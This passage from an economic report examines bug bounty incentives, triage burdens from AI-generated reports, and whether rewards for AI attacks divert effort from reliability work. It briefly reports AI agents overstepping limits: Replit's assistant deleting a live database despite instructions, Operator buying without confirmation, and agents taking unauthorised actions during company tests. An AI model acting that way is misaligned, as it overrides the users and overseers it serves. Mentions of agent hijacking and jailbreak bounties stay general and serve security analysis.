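Only top-tier reports rose significantly at the 5% level, though the rise in high-merit reports came close. Google's reviewers label reports of exceptional quality "high merit", so part of that rise could come from people writing up their findings more carefully. Average monthly reports of both kinds still rose when the team excluded cloud flaws, and neither kind rose significantly in the comparison programmes.

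#### The shift away from the middle tier

While reports about the top two tiers increased, the share of flaws in Tier 2, which covers ordinary Google applications, fell by 15 percentage points, or about half. The total number of flaws rose, but not enough to keep the number in Tier 2 from falling. The paper's figures imply a drop from about ten Tier 2 flaws a month to about seven.

Rewards for ordinary applications had gone up too. Before July 2024, a flaw that let an attacker run code on Google's servers earned up to $31,337 in any of the top three tiers. Afterwards, it earned up to $75,000 in an ordinary application and up to $101,010 in the two tiers above. This gave bug hunters a new reason to prefer the more sensitive products, and they seem to have responded to the difference between the rewards as well as to their size.

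Some of the shift may instead come from how reviewers classified reports. Google rewrote its tier descriptions when it raised the rewards, so reviewers may have sorted similar flaws differently before and after. This is less likely to explain the rise in high-merit reports, because that label doesn't depend on the tier.

### Calculating the elasticity

*Elasticity* is the percentage change in the number of reports divided by the percentage change in the reward. Doubling the reward doubles the number of reports if elasticity is 1, but adds only about 20% if it is 0.2.

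High-merit reports rose by 211%, from 1.50 to 4.67 a month, and the average payment for them rose by 157%, from $5,064 to $13,017. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives an elasticity of 1.34. For all flaws of high or critical severity, reports rose by 55% and average pay by 230%, an elasticity of 0.24.

The high-merit figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.36 to 5.39. An average of 4.67 a month is only 28 reports in the six months after the increase, so a few more or fewer would have changed the result a lot. The top-tier figure of 7.24 is even less precise. Google had been receiving roughly one report of a top-tier flaw every three months, and afterwards received a little over three a month. Almost any increase from such a low base is large in percentage terms. These results are good evidence that reports of top-tier flaws increased, but another company can't use them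 to predict how many additional reports its money would buy.

The calculation also uses the average amount Google paid, which depends on what people find as well as on the posted rewards. In the comparison programmes, average pay per flaw rose by 76% although the posted rewards stayed about the same. Some of the rise in the main programme's average pay may likewise have come from better reports rather than higher pay for the same report.

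A low elasticity makes additional reports expensive, because the company also pays the higher price for flaws that people would have reported anyway. Judging by the averages, Google's monthly spending on ordinary reports rose from about $53,000 to $202,000, for 13 more flaws. Each additional flaw therefore cost about $11,500, although the average payment was $4,175. For flaws of high or critical severity, the same calculation gives about $17,000 each. The extra spending could still be worth the money if one of the additional flaws would have led to a major breach.

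Google's overall elasticity of 0.21 is close to an earlier estimate of between 0.1 and 0.2 for a typical programme on HackerOne. Sridhar and Ng (2021) made that estimate in *Hacking for good*, using data from programmes that together received more than 50,000 valid reports between 2014 and 2020. The typical programme received four valid reports a month, so doubling its bounties would bring in roughly one more every two months. Ng worked at HackerOne, which gave the researchers access to private data but has an interest in showing that companies can run a useful bounty cheaply.

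Sridhar and Ng think their estimate is probably too low because they could not account for the severity of the flaws. Google's results suggest that higher payouts may greatly increase reports of the most valuable flaws while barely changing the total number of reports. HackerOne's programme managers similarly told Sridhar and Ng that newcomers eager for exposure care little about payouts, while the best hunters have other opportunities and care more.

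### Veterans and newcomers

Wang and colleagues next asked who had found the additional flaws. They defined veterans as people who had reported to the programme before the increase. Veterans found more top-tier and high-merit flaws afterwards, while their share of all flaws stayed about the same. The team concludes that higher rewards redirected veterans towards more valuable targets.

About as many people submitted a first report each month after the increase as before, and most newcomers never found a valid flaw. But a small group of those who joined after the increase found unusually many flaws in their first six months, including high-value ones. The study's data can't show whether they were more skilled than earlier newcomers, were working harder because of the higher rewards, or had moved from other companies' bounties. None of the group's most productive members came from the two comparison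 programmes.

To explain this pattern, Wang and colleagues distinguish between professional and incidental researchers. Professionals rely on finding flaws as a major source of income, so they go where the pay is best. Incidental researchers may hunt as a hobby or come across a flaw while using a product. They need enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but beyond that a higher reward has little effect. Since they are the majority, a large increase in rewards can leave the number of participants almost unchanged.

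This explanation fits the data, but the team couldn't test it directly because they had no information about participants' jobs or incomes. *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs* (2017) drew a related distinction, based partly on a survey. People who worked across many programmes saw themselves as bug bounty hunters or security researchers, while those who worked on one project saw themselves as security researchers or developers, not bounty hunters. The two distinctions don't match exactly, because the second group often put a lot of effort into their chosen project.

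### What motivates bug hunters

Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, asked 56 bug hunters to list everything that affected their decisions. They then had 159 people rate the importance of the resulting 54 factors, and finally interviewed 24.

The researchers converted the ratings into scores that show how likely a participant is to rank one factor above another. Money scored 0.191 as a benefit of bug hunting and learning scored 0.170, so the chance of ranking money above learning is 0.191 ÷ (0.191 + 0.170), or about 53%. Enjoyment came third, at 0.140. Reputation scored only 0.048, so participants would rank money above it about 80% of the time. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work had suggested reputation might matter as much as money.

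When people chose between programmes, scope ranked first (0.156), ahead of expected reward (0.120). Most of the interviewees preferred a wide scope because it gave them more places to find something. Seven said that a programme's reward table was a poor guide to what they would earn, because their earnings also depended on factors such as how many flaws they expected to find. One preferred a programme without "really huge payouts" that they knew well enough to submit more reports.

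The interviews also help explain why Google's increase had uneven effects. Three people who specialised in severe flaws wanted large rewards for those and cared less about the other rewards. Another three looked mainly at the rewards for low and medium flaws, because they thought they were unlikely to find a critical one. Raising only the top reward would appeal mainly to the first group.

Most participants did not make a living from bounties. Of those who gave their income in the rating survey, more than three-quarters earned less than $30,000 a year from bug hunting, and about one in ten earned $75,000 or more. A little over half spent less than ten hours a week on it. Akgul and colleagues recruited most of their survey participants from people with published bug reports, so they probably missed many who had tried and given up.

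Money mattered less in a 2019 survey by HackerOne. *Making Markets for Information Security* (2022) reports that about 40% of respondents said they took part in bug bounties to learn and build a career, 14% for the money and 13% for fun. The sample was not representative, and HackerOne uses such surveys for marketing. People may also understate how much they care about money, which is a reason to give Google's records of what researchers did more weight than either survey.

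### Do programmes compete for the same people?

If a company raises its rewards, it may gain reports at the expense of other companies. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, found signs of such competition among 35 public programmes on HackerOne. For each new programme that opened in a month, existing ones received about one to two fewer reports that month.

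Their explanation is that flaws are easier to find in a new programme. In the programmes they studied, the rate of discovery fell roughly as time since launch to the power −0.4, so a programme would receive about 40% as many discoveries in its tenth week as in its first. Flaws found later paid more on average, but not enough to offset an individual hunter's lower chance of finding one. Bounty size at new programmes had only a weak effect, which was marginally significant in just one of the three models that included it.

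Sridhar and Ng objected that causation could run the other way, since companies may decide to open a bounty because of how many reports existing programmes receive. To avoid this problem, they looked at increases in new programmes that followed publicised data breaches, on the assumption that breaches make companies want a bounty but don't otherwise affect reports to existing programmes. They found that new programmes had no significant effect on reports to existing ones. But the thesis version of the same study, *Hacking for Good*, reports that new programmes do reduce them. Because the two versions disagree, the study is not firm evidence that competition is harmless.

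In Google's data, only a handful of researchers switched between the main programme and the two comparison programmes, and the reward increase did not noticeably change this. Google's experts thought switching was difficult because the programmes cover different kinds of software. Researchers who know how to break one kind of product may need months to learn another, even if it pays more.

### What carries over to AI bounties

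No comparable data from an AI bounty has come to light. Companies that run these programmes could make the comparison from their own records, but the figures they have released don't show how reports changed when rewards did. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) notes that past exercises in attacking AI systems used different incentives. For instance, some contests gave no points to attacks that took more than a set number of turns, which would discourage people from looking for slower ones. But the exercises also differed in length and in the limits they placed on participants, so comparing their results would not isolate the effect of money.

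The closest data on AI are in an appendix to the Google study. In 2025 Google added AI products to its programme for abuse, one of the two comparison programmes, and high-merit reports there increased. Most of the additional reports concerned the new AI products. This is consistent with what bug hunters told Akgul and colleagues about the importance of scope, but it doesn't show that higher payouts change what researchers look for. New products also tend to have more undiscovered flaws, which may explain some of the increase.

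Some of the Google findings probably apply to AI. Hijacking an agent or finding a universal jailbreak takes skill and time, so the people who can do it are likely to behave like professionals and compare what different programmes pay. A large reward for one kind of attack could draw them away from others, as Google's higher rewards seem to have drawn people away from ordinary applications. Someone who notices a chatbot's mistake while using it is closer to an incidental researcher, and even a very large reward would make little difference to how many such mistakes they come across.

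The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. Google's programme was more than ten years old, and many people already knew how to find flaws in its websites. Fewer people may have the skills to attack AI agents, so a higher reward might bring in few extra reports until more people learn them. But the field is new and more flaws are still easy to find, so reports might increase quickly.

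Higher rewards could also have less effect when the rules are unclear. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, which found that bonuses work if people believe that more effort will improve their results. A bug hunter who looks for a missing access check knows roughly what Google will accept. The rules for AI flaws are often less clear, so bug hunters may be less sure that more effort will earn them a reward.

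The study's main analysis also stops in December 2024, partly because AI tools changed bug hunting after that. In 2025 many people began using AI to write reports, and bounty programmes received a surge of worthless ones. Total reports to Google's main programme kept growing that year, but top-tier and high-merit reports seemed to taper off in its later months. The easier high-value flaws may have run out after the rush in late 2024. If AI tools make it easier to search for flaws and write them up, a higher reward could now produce many more reports, both good and bad, than it did in 2024.

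Even a large rise in good reports doesn't show how much harm a company has avoided. Wang and colleagues counted flaws that outsiders reported to Google, but they don't know how many of these Google's own engineers would have found soon afterwards. They also don't know how many flaws existed in total, which changes whenever Google releases new code. The number of reports may be an even worse measure of avoided harm for AI systems, because many of the additional reports could be rewordings of the same attack.

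OpenAI's November 2026 reward increase could provide a better test than Anthropic's increase for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic was also strengthening its classifiers at the time, so outsiders can't isolate the effect of the money from the number of jailbreaks found. If OpenAI published monthly counts of valid reports by severity from before and after its increase, for both its security and safety programmes, outsiders could see whether higher rewards for conventional flaws had drawn researchers away from looking for ways to hijack agents.

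## How much staff time does a bounty consume?

A company that raises its rewards also has to check any extra reports that arrive, including those that earn nothing. Wang and colleagues write that Google's security engineers assess every report, although most lead to no bug. Reward tables don't show how much time this takes. No figures have been found for the hours that AI bounties spend on triage, so the best evidence comes from software projects.

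### The cost of a valid report

Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports a month and its staff spend an average of 45 minutes checking each one. That takes 750 hours, roughly the work of five full-time people. If 5% of the reports are valid, the company learns of 50 real flaws, which works out to 15 hours of checking per flaw. If 15% are valid, it learns of 150, at five hours per flaw. The checking time per valid flaw is the time per report divided by the valid share, so halving the time per report helps as much as doubling the valid share.

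If an engineer's time costs $75 an hour, checking costs $1,125 per valid flaw in the first case and $375 in the second. OpenAI's average payment in early 2026 was about $591, so a company with similar rewards and few valid reports could spend nearly twice as much on checking as on rewards.

Better reports make each flaw quicker to find, but they don't reduce the total work because somebody still has to repair the flaws. The table assumes ten hours of repair per valid flaw.

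| Valid share | Valid flaws | Hours of checking | Hours of repair | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 750 | 500 | 1,250 |
| 15% | 150 | 750 | 1,500 | 2,250 |

In the second case the company fixes three times as many flaws with less than twice the work. This is worthwhile if it has enough staff, but otherwise known flaws pile up because nobody has time to fix them.

### Why rewards attract weak reports

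A report with a 1% chance of earning $500 is worth $5 on average to the person who sends it. Few people would spend two hours writing a report for $5, but with a language model they can produce a plausible one in minutes. Someone who sends 100 such reports can expect one payment, while the company's staff spend 75 hours on them, or 45 minutes each.

Language models save much less time on checking a bug report than on writing one, because a reviewer still has to find out whether the software behaves as the report claims. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reported that many AI-generated submissions to Google's open-source bounty contained made-up steps for triggering a flaw. A reviewer may have to try the steps before discovering that they are made up.

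Weak reports were common before language models could write good ones. The curl project, which makes a free tool for transferring data over the internet, opened a bounty in April 2019. Stenberg (2024), its founder and lead developer, wrote in *curl bug-bounty stats* that 65.3% of incoming reports did not describe a bug of any kind. Some people had run automatic scanners on the code or the project's website and insisted the results deserved a reward.

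### How curl's problem changed

During 2025 and early 2026, curl received more and more machine-written junk reports. In LWN's *Stenberg*, Stenberg complains that they took a serious mental toll and sometimes a long time to disprove. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying bounties. In its new policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said the bounty gave people "too strong incentives" to invent problems in bad faith. But Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

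The number of reports fell at first, though some junk still arrived (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 12 February 2026). The project had also left HackerOne for GitHub, which may have put some people off. In March it returned to HackerOne, still without paying bounties, and Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that junk was no longer a problem. Asked what curl had done to improve the reports, Stenberg (posting as bagder) answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". By April the share of reports that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to about 15 or 16%, and the volume of reports had doubled again, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a machine-written summary of his post.

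The junk reports stopped after curl ended its bounty, but the tools also improved within weeks, so curl's experience doesn't show how much each change contributed. Ending payment doesn't necessarily lighten the load, since curl received more reports after it stopped paying than before.

In late May, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that security reports were arriving at a rate of more than one a day, double the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. He was spending almost all his time on them. For a real flaw, he had to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, work out when the mistake entered the code, write a public advisory and correspond with the researcher. Most of these steps come after he has confirmed the flaw, so accurate reports gave him more work than false ones. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 5 June 2026 mentions an apology to other developers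 because security reports had kept him from reviewing their proposed changes.

The project then refused all vulnerability reports for the whole of July. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) says the maintainers used the time to review pending features, work on neglected code, improve the documentation and take holidays. No emergency occurred, though he could not yet tell whether attackers had gained anything from the pause. This is unusually direct evidence of the work that triage displaces in a small project, but it doesn't show whether an AI company's staff would spend the time saved on reliability.

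The pause did not solve the problem. In October, curl released fixes for 22 vulnerabilities, earlier than planned because one was serious (Stenberg, 2026, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*). By November, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

#### Real bugs that are not vulnerabilities

About 43% of the reports curl received earlier in 2026 described an ordinary bug with no security consequence, and about 15% identified a vulnerability. The remaining two-fifths or so described no real bug, compared with about two-thirds in 2024. The periods don't match exactly, but the figures suggest that honest mistakes are still common even though invented flaws have almost disappeared.

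A scan by Anthropic shows that security findings can create a lot of work even when few of them are vulnerabilities. Curl enrolled in the company's free OSS-Scanner service, and on 5 November received an e-mail claiming 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg and his colleagues confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the weakness it described. Only 11% of the findings were vulnerabilities, but 91% identified something to fix, and 11 of the bugs were still outstanding when Stenberg wrote about them.

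Many of these problems would probably never affect a user, because the models find them in strange combinations of options that no real application uses. Stenberg has begun rejecting more of them as vulnerabilities and is considering leaving the service if its findings remain so trivial. But a researcher at Anthropic used the same scanner to find the serious flaw that led to October's early release. Curl's maintainers therefore can't safely ignore the scanner's reports, and they have to check them to find out which ones matter.

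Since 26 October, curl has asked researchers to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. Stenberg does not expect each report to take less work, but he hopes more people will share the work. Public reports also show attackers the flaws before curl ships a fix. He accepts this for minor flaws, which have made up more than 90% of submissions in recent years.

### Pauses at HackerOne and Google

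The Internet Bug Bounty, which HackerOne administers and several software companies fund, pays for flaws in open-source software. According to CSO Online's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* (2026), it has awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, 80% of it for finding flaws and 20% for repairing them. That split made more sense when flaws were hard to find. In spring 2026 HackerOne paused submissions, saying that AI had shifted the balance between the discovery of flaws and the capacity to repair them.

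Node.js, a widely used system for running web applications, had depended on this money to reward researchers for good reports. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* explains that the project stopped paying rewards but continued the work of accepting and checking reports.

Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* attributes the pause to an overwhelming number of AI-generated reports. HackerOne's statement instead describes a shortage of people to make repairs, which would remain even if every report were valid. When a reporter later asked whether AI-generated reports had played a part, a spokesperson did not answer directly, according to Blizine (2026).

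Google tried stricter rules before it closed its open-source bounty in October 2026. In March, CSO Online reported that the programme would no longer accept AI-generated submissions, but in the passage it quoted, Google asked only for higher-quality proof, which a researcher could supply with or without AI. The programme received 192 reports in 2025 and paid for 62 of them, according to heise's *Google*. At 45 minutes each, 192 reports would take 144 hours, less than a month of one person's time. Either the later surge in reports was very large or Google's checks take far longer than 45 minutes.

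Google also raised its top Android reward to $1.5 million in 2026 and now puts quality and real-world impact ahead of volume, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026).

### GitHub's two programmes

GitHub had told researchers that a person must check any AI-generated report before submitting it, according to a CSO Online article reposted on longform.social. GitHub can't tell whether anyone has, and its queue kept growing. On 27 July 2026 it split its bounty into a public programme and a permanent invitation-only one, and replaced most of the old payment ranges with fixed amounts. GitHub (2026) published the payment scales for both programmes.

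| Severity | Public programme | Invitation-only programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub's public rewards are at most half what they were. A critical flaw previously earned $20,000 to $30,000 or more, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Invited researchers get higher pay, faster answers and closer contact with GitHub's engineers in return for consistently good work.

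A researcher qualifies for rewards three to four times the public rates with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Seven low findings earn only $1,750 at public rates, but the prospect of larger rewards could encourage newcomers to send in the minor flaws that take up GitHub's time, although these must be valid to count.

Newcomers to the public programme can send at most four reports until they build enough of a reputation on HackerOne. The limit stops one person from sending hundreds, but it doesn't cap the total, since 1,000 newcomers could still send 4,000. It also penalises someone who makes a few honest mistakes early on.

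The lower public rewards might also lead productive newcomers to choose companies that pay them more. After Google increased its rewards in 2024, a small group of newcomers found unusually many flaws. GitHub has reduced this risk by admitting anyone who finds a single critical flaw to its invited programme, but it still pays that researcher $10,000 for the flaw, a third or less of the invited rate.

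### What other remedies would cost

Deposits would discourage people from sending reports that are unlikely to be valid. Suppose a researcher pays $10 with each report and gets it back if the report is valid. If each report has a 1% chance of earning $500, she would lose an average of $4.90 per report, so she would have no financial reason to send 100 of them. A skilled researcher whose reports succeed half the time would still gain an average of $245 per report.

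But a deposit also deters people who find a flaw by chance and don't want a reward. Ten dollars is a larger sum in some countries than in others, and a company that keeps the deposits from rejected reports has a reason to reject more of them. A fair scheme would also refund deposits for duplicate reports.

Automated triage is meant to reduce the time staff spend on each report. In *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*, Nitu describes how the software company Splunk uses it. He argues that a general-purpose model can summarise a report but can't judge it reliably until someone teaches it the product's design, its known false alarms and the rules for duplicates and evidence. People at Splunk still make the final decision. This is a company's account of its own system, but curl's experience supports his caution about models' judgement. Anthropic's scanner labelled 40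 findings as vulnerabilities that curl's maintainers did not classify that way.

Such a filter's accuracy matters more than its speed. In the earlier example with 5% valid reports, suppose a filter removes 60% of the invalid ones but also 10% of the valid ones. Staff would have 425 reports left to check, which would take about 319 hours instead of 750, or about seven hours per valid flaw instead of 15. The company would also have discarded five real flaws without knowing it. If one of them was critical, saving 431 hours might not be worth missing it. A person can recheck a sample of the discarded reports to estimate how often this happens, but that takes up some of the time saved.

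Bonuses for good reports move part of the work to the researcher. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI pays its report-quality bonus because a reliable demonstration isolates the bug and shows when an attacker can exploit it. A 15% bonus on a $5,000 reward is $750, which would pay for ten hours of an engineer's time at $75 an hour. On a $500 reward, the bonus is $75, or one hour. The larger bonus may still be worthwhile if it leads to a faster fix for a dangerous flaw.

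A working demonstration used to show that the sender had some skill, but Stenberg points out that a model can now often produce one after a prompt or two. A demonstration still saves reviewers time because they can run it and see the result. He most misses a short opening paragraph written by a person, because machine-written reports run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves.

#### Finding the flaws first

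A company can also use models to search its own systems, so that outsiders have fewer flaws left to report. OpenAI's Defense Factory is meant to do this. *The defender’s window is closing* describes a cycle in which OpenAI lists its systems, searches them for flaws, reproduces each finding, assigns it to somebody and verifies the repair. Reproducing findings before assigning them should give engineers fewer false alarms than raw scans would, and when the company finds a flaw itself, no outside reporter can argue about payment.

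Replacing a bounty with a project like this would still take a lot of staff time. The project began with a sprint that involved more than 250 people, covered over 100 service areas and took priority over everything except critical business operations. If each person spent only one 40-hour week on it, the sprint used 10,000 hours, more than the 9,000 hours a year of checking in the example above. The comparison is rough because the sprint's hours also included discovery and repair. OpenAI also kept its bounty.

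In its playbook for other companies, OpenAI recommends measuring whether validation removes noise, where findings stall before they reach someone who can fix them, and how much human effort the system needs. These measurements would be useful for any bounty programme to publish.

OpenAI also had to pay for human checking when it searched other people's software in *Patch the Planet*, its project to improve open-source security. Engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed every finding before a maintainer saw it, because even the best models produce many false alarms. This spared the volunteer maintainers the work of sorting through the raw results. A bounty usually leaves that work to the company receiving the reports, since anyone can run a model on its product and submit the output.

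### Is the load heavier for AI failures?

Far more people can get a chatbot to misbehave than can find a flaw in curl, so a bounty for AI failures could attract many more reports. Companies haven't published the figures needed to check this. Google and OpenAI have released counts of valid or rewarded reports of AI flaws, but not of all the reports their staff had to read.

Gray Swan's 2025 contest produced 62,000 successful attacks. If a person had spent 45 minutes checking each one, the work would have taken 46,500 hours, or about 26 people working for a year. The contest was manageable only because it used automated judges.

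The staff time needed therefore depends heavily on whether a company can define success in advance. Anthropic does this in its biology programme, and also limits the number of reports by vetting testers. An open invitation to report anything harmful would take much more staff time, because somebody would have to judge each behaviour.

This gives companies a practical reason to exclude jailbreaks, unrelated to the harm they cause. A reviewer might need two minutes to recognise a report as out of scope and close it, so 1,000 such reports would take about 33 hours instead of 750.

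## Do bounties for attacks divert effort from reliability failures?

When a reviewer closes a report of a wrong tax figure as out of scope, the company saves time, but the assistant can still get the next client's tax wrong. If bounties draw people and money towards attacks, fewer people and less money may be left for fixing such errors.

### How often agents fail without an attacker

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests used 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made the agents' tools fail at random and asked each agent how confident it was in its work. They left out deliberate attacks,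 so the results describe ordinary use.

Their measures separate reliability from accuracy. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its *outcome consistency* on that task is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that approves the same refund request in three out of five attempts scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04. If an agent with 60% accuracy completes the same 60% of tasks every time, its owner can learn which tasks not to give it, but the owner can't do this if the agent has a 60% chance of success on every task.

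Accuracy rose steadily from older to newer models, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Recent models broke fewer of the airline's rules, and their stated confidence was closer to their real success rate. But they still often failed tasks they had completed on another attempt, and several did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing the meaning. The most common rule violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is close to what went wrong for the accountant's client.

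The study covers two sets of tasks, with one way of running the agents on each. A language model judged the rule violations. The newest models tested include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the study doesn't cover the latest releases.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has found a similar weakness in software work. It estimates how long a task an agent can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time human experts take. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* gives about 16 hours at 50%, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives about four hours at 80%.

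METR does not publish a horizon for 99% success, even for software tasks, so it has no estimate for an accountant who could accept one wrong figure in a hundred. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring this horizon would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It also warns that METR's current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities they track were getting harder to measure.

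Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, argues that a graph based on 50% success does not address reliable performance. He is right that 50% is a low bar, but the gap between the two horizons reflects more than inconsistency. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results only on the rest. Measurement error also explains part of the gap. METR (2026) estimated that correcting for errors in the human times might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the correction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. If Opus 4.5's 50% horizon were 30% lower, it would still be more than seven times its 80% horizon.

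Agents seem to do worse on real work. Naam used data that Google and OpenAI published about their own staff's use of agents, and estimated that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. These times aren't directly comparable with METR's four hours, because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster.

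Agents have also done damage outside tests. Rabanser and colleagues describe three cases with no attacker. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A New York City government chatbot gave businesses advice that was illegal to follow.

AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic also took unauthorised actions against outside organisations in 2026, but during the companies' own tests and training, which public bounty hunters could not inspect.

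### A model of two competing tasks

Holmström and Milgrom studied a more general version of the diversion problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), where a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them well. For example, if a school pays teachers for raising test scores, they may spend less time encouraging curiosity, which the school can't measure. The employer may do better with a flat salary than with a strong reward for the measurable task.

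Attacks and errors fit this description fairly well. A company can check whether a planted e-mail hijacks an assistant, but it can't easily tell whose work made the assistant slightly less likely to get a tax figure wrong.

A simple version of the model shows when diversion occurs. Suppose somebody puts effort *a* into attacks and *r* into reliability, and gains *w_a* and *w_r* from each unit. The gain needn't be a bounty. For reliability it might be a salary, a publication or the satisfaction of fixing something. The effort costs:

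½(a² + r²) + kar

The squared terms mean that each additional hour on a task is harder to find than the one before. The number *k* describes how the tasks affect each other. If it is positive, time spent on one makes time for the other scarcer, and if it is negative, work on one makes the other easier, for instance because both use the same testing tools.

She works on each task until one more unit would cost as much as it gains, so w_a = a + kr and w_r = r + ka. Solving these two equations gives her effort on reliability:

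r = (w_r − k·w_a) / (1 − k²)

The table shows what happens if the reward for attacks rises from 1 to 1.5 while w_r stays at 1.

| k | How the tasks interact | Effort on attacks (a) | Effort on reliability (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | They compete | 0.67 → 1.33 | 0.67 → 0.33 |
| 0 | They don't affect each other | 1 → 1.5 | 1 → 1 |
| −0.5 | They help each other | 2 → 2.67 | 2 → 2.33 |

When the two tasks compete, raising the reward for attacks by 50% halves the work on reliability, and doubling the reward would eliminate it. When work on one task makes the other easier, the same 50% increase leads to more work on reliability. People who disagree about diversion therefore disagree mainly about k, the degree to which the tasks compete or complement each other, which nobody has measured for AI companies.

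Diversion isn't necessarily harmful. In the first row, reliability loses 0.33 units of effort and attacks gain 0.67. The change does net harm only if a unit of reliability work prevents more than twice as much harm as a unit of work on attacks. Raising w_r by 0.25 would return reliability work to its original level, so pressure from customers could cancel the effect of a higher bounty.

The value of k probably differs between a freelance hacker, an engineer at OpenAI and a finance department with a fixed budget.

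### Do outside researchers change what they work on?

Bug hunters can't spend the same hours attacking an AI assistant and checking its arithmetic. When Google raised its rewards in 2024, reports shifted from ordinary applications to more sensitive products, so bug hunters evidently move towards better pay. But Google paid for both kinds of report, whereas it has never paid outsiders for reporting hallucinations. Its bug hunters may therefore have been doing little reliability work for higher rewards to displace.

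Many bounty hunters might not work on reliability even without bounties for attacks. Few of Google's bug hunters switched even between its own programmes, and measuring reliability would be a bigger change for most of them. The study by Rabanser and colleagues needed more than 14,000 runs (191 tasks, five attempts and 15 models), not counting those in which the researchers reworded instructions or broke tools. Work on that scale is a job for a research group with a computing budget. It also produces rates and averages, while a bounty hunter usually looks for one striking failure.

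The skills needed to find attacks and reliability failures partly overlap. Rewording an instruction until an agent fails is similar to looking for a jailbreak, so someone good at one would probably be good at the other. Academics also move between the two subjects more easily than freelancers. Kapoor, who helped lead the reliability study, had earlier co-written the appeal for a safe harbour for people who test AI systems. A large prize for attacks could draw researchers like him away from work on errors.

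Companies can support outside reliability research without a bounty. OpenAI and Google gave Rabanser and colleagues computing credits for their experiments. The paper doesn't give the value of the credits, so they can't be compared with what either company pays for attacks.

The number of hours at stake seems small. Testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on Anthropic's first classifier bounty, or a little over two and a half years of full-time work for one person. If they would otherwise have spent a tenth of that time on reliability, the bounty diverted about three months of one person's work. The tenth is only a guess, because nobody seems to have surveyed bounty hunters about what they would have done instead.

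### Do companies move their engineers?

Diversion inside a company could matter more, since its engineers can change the model and outsiders can't. At curl, security reports kept the lead developer from reviewing other people's code. But curl is a small project, and a large AI company can assign security reports and other work to different people. Holmström and Milgrom similarly recommended giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different workers, so that rewarding one kind doesn't draw effort away from the other.

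A rough calculation suggests that OpenAI's security bounty needs only a few people. The company rewarded about 200 flaws in the year to March 2026. If each flaw takes ten hours to repair, each report takes 45 minutes to check and 5% of reports are valid, as in the earlier triage example, the work comes to 2,000 hours of repair and 3,000 of checking, or roughly three full-time jobs. Even if the real figure is several times higher, it would not be large for a company of OpenAI's size.

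Whether fixing attacks diverts effort from reliability may depend less on how many hours the fixes take than on who does the work. If engineers fix a hijacking flaw by adding an approval step, almost any product team can do it. But retraining the model requires the same specialists and computing power as making it more accurate, so those two tasks are likely to compete.

Bounty reports may also get attention sooner because companies promise to answer them. Piao and colleagues found that 65% of the policies that mention AI flaws include a commitment about response or resolution times, compared with 31% of those that don't. A customer who complains about a wrong figure may have no such promise, so her complaint can wait while engineers handle reports with deadlines. That would divert effort from reliability even if no engineers changed teams. This is plausible, but the policies don't show how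 engineers set their priorities.

#### The nearest thing to staffing data

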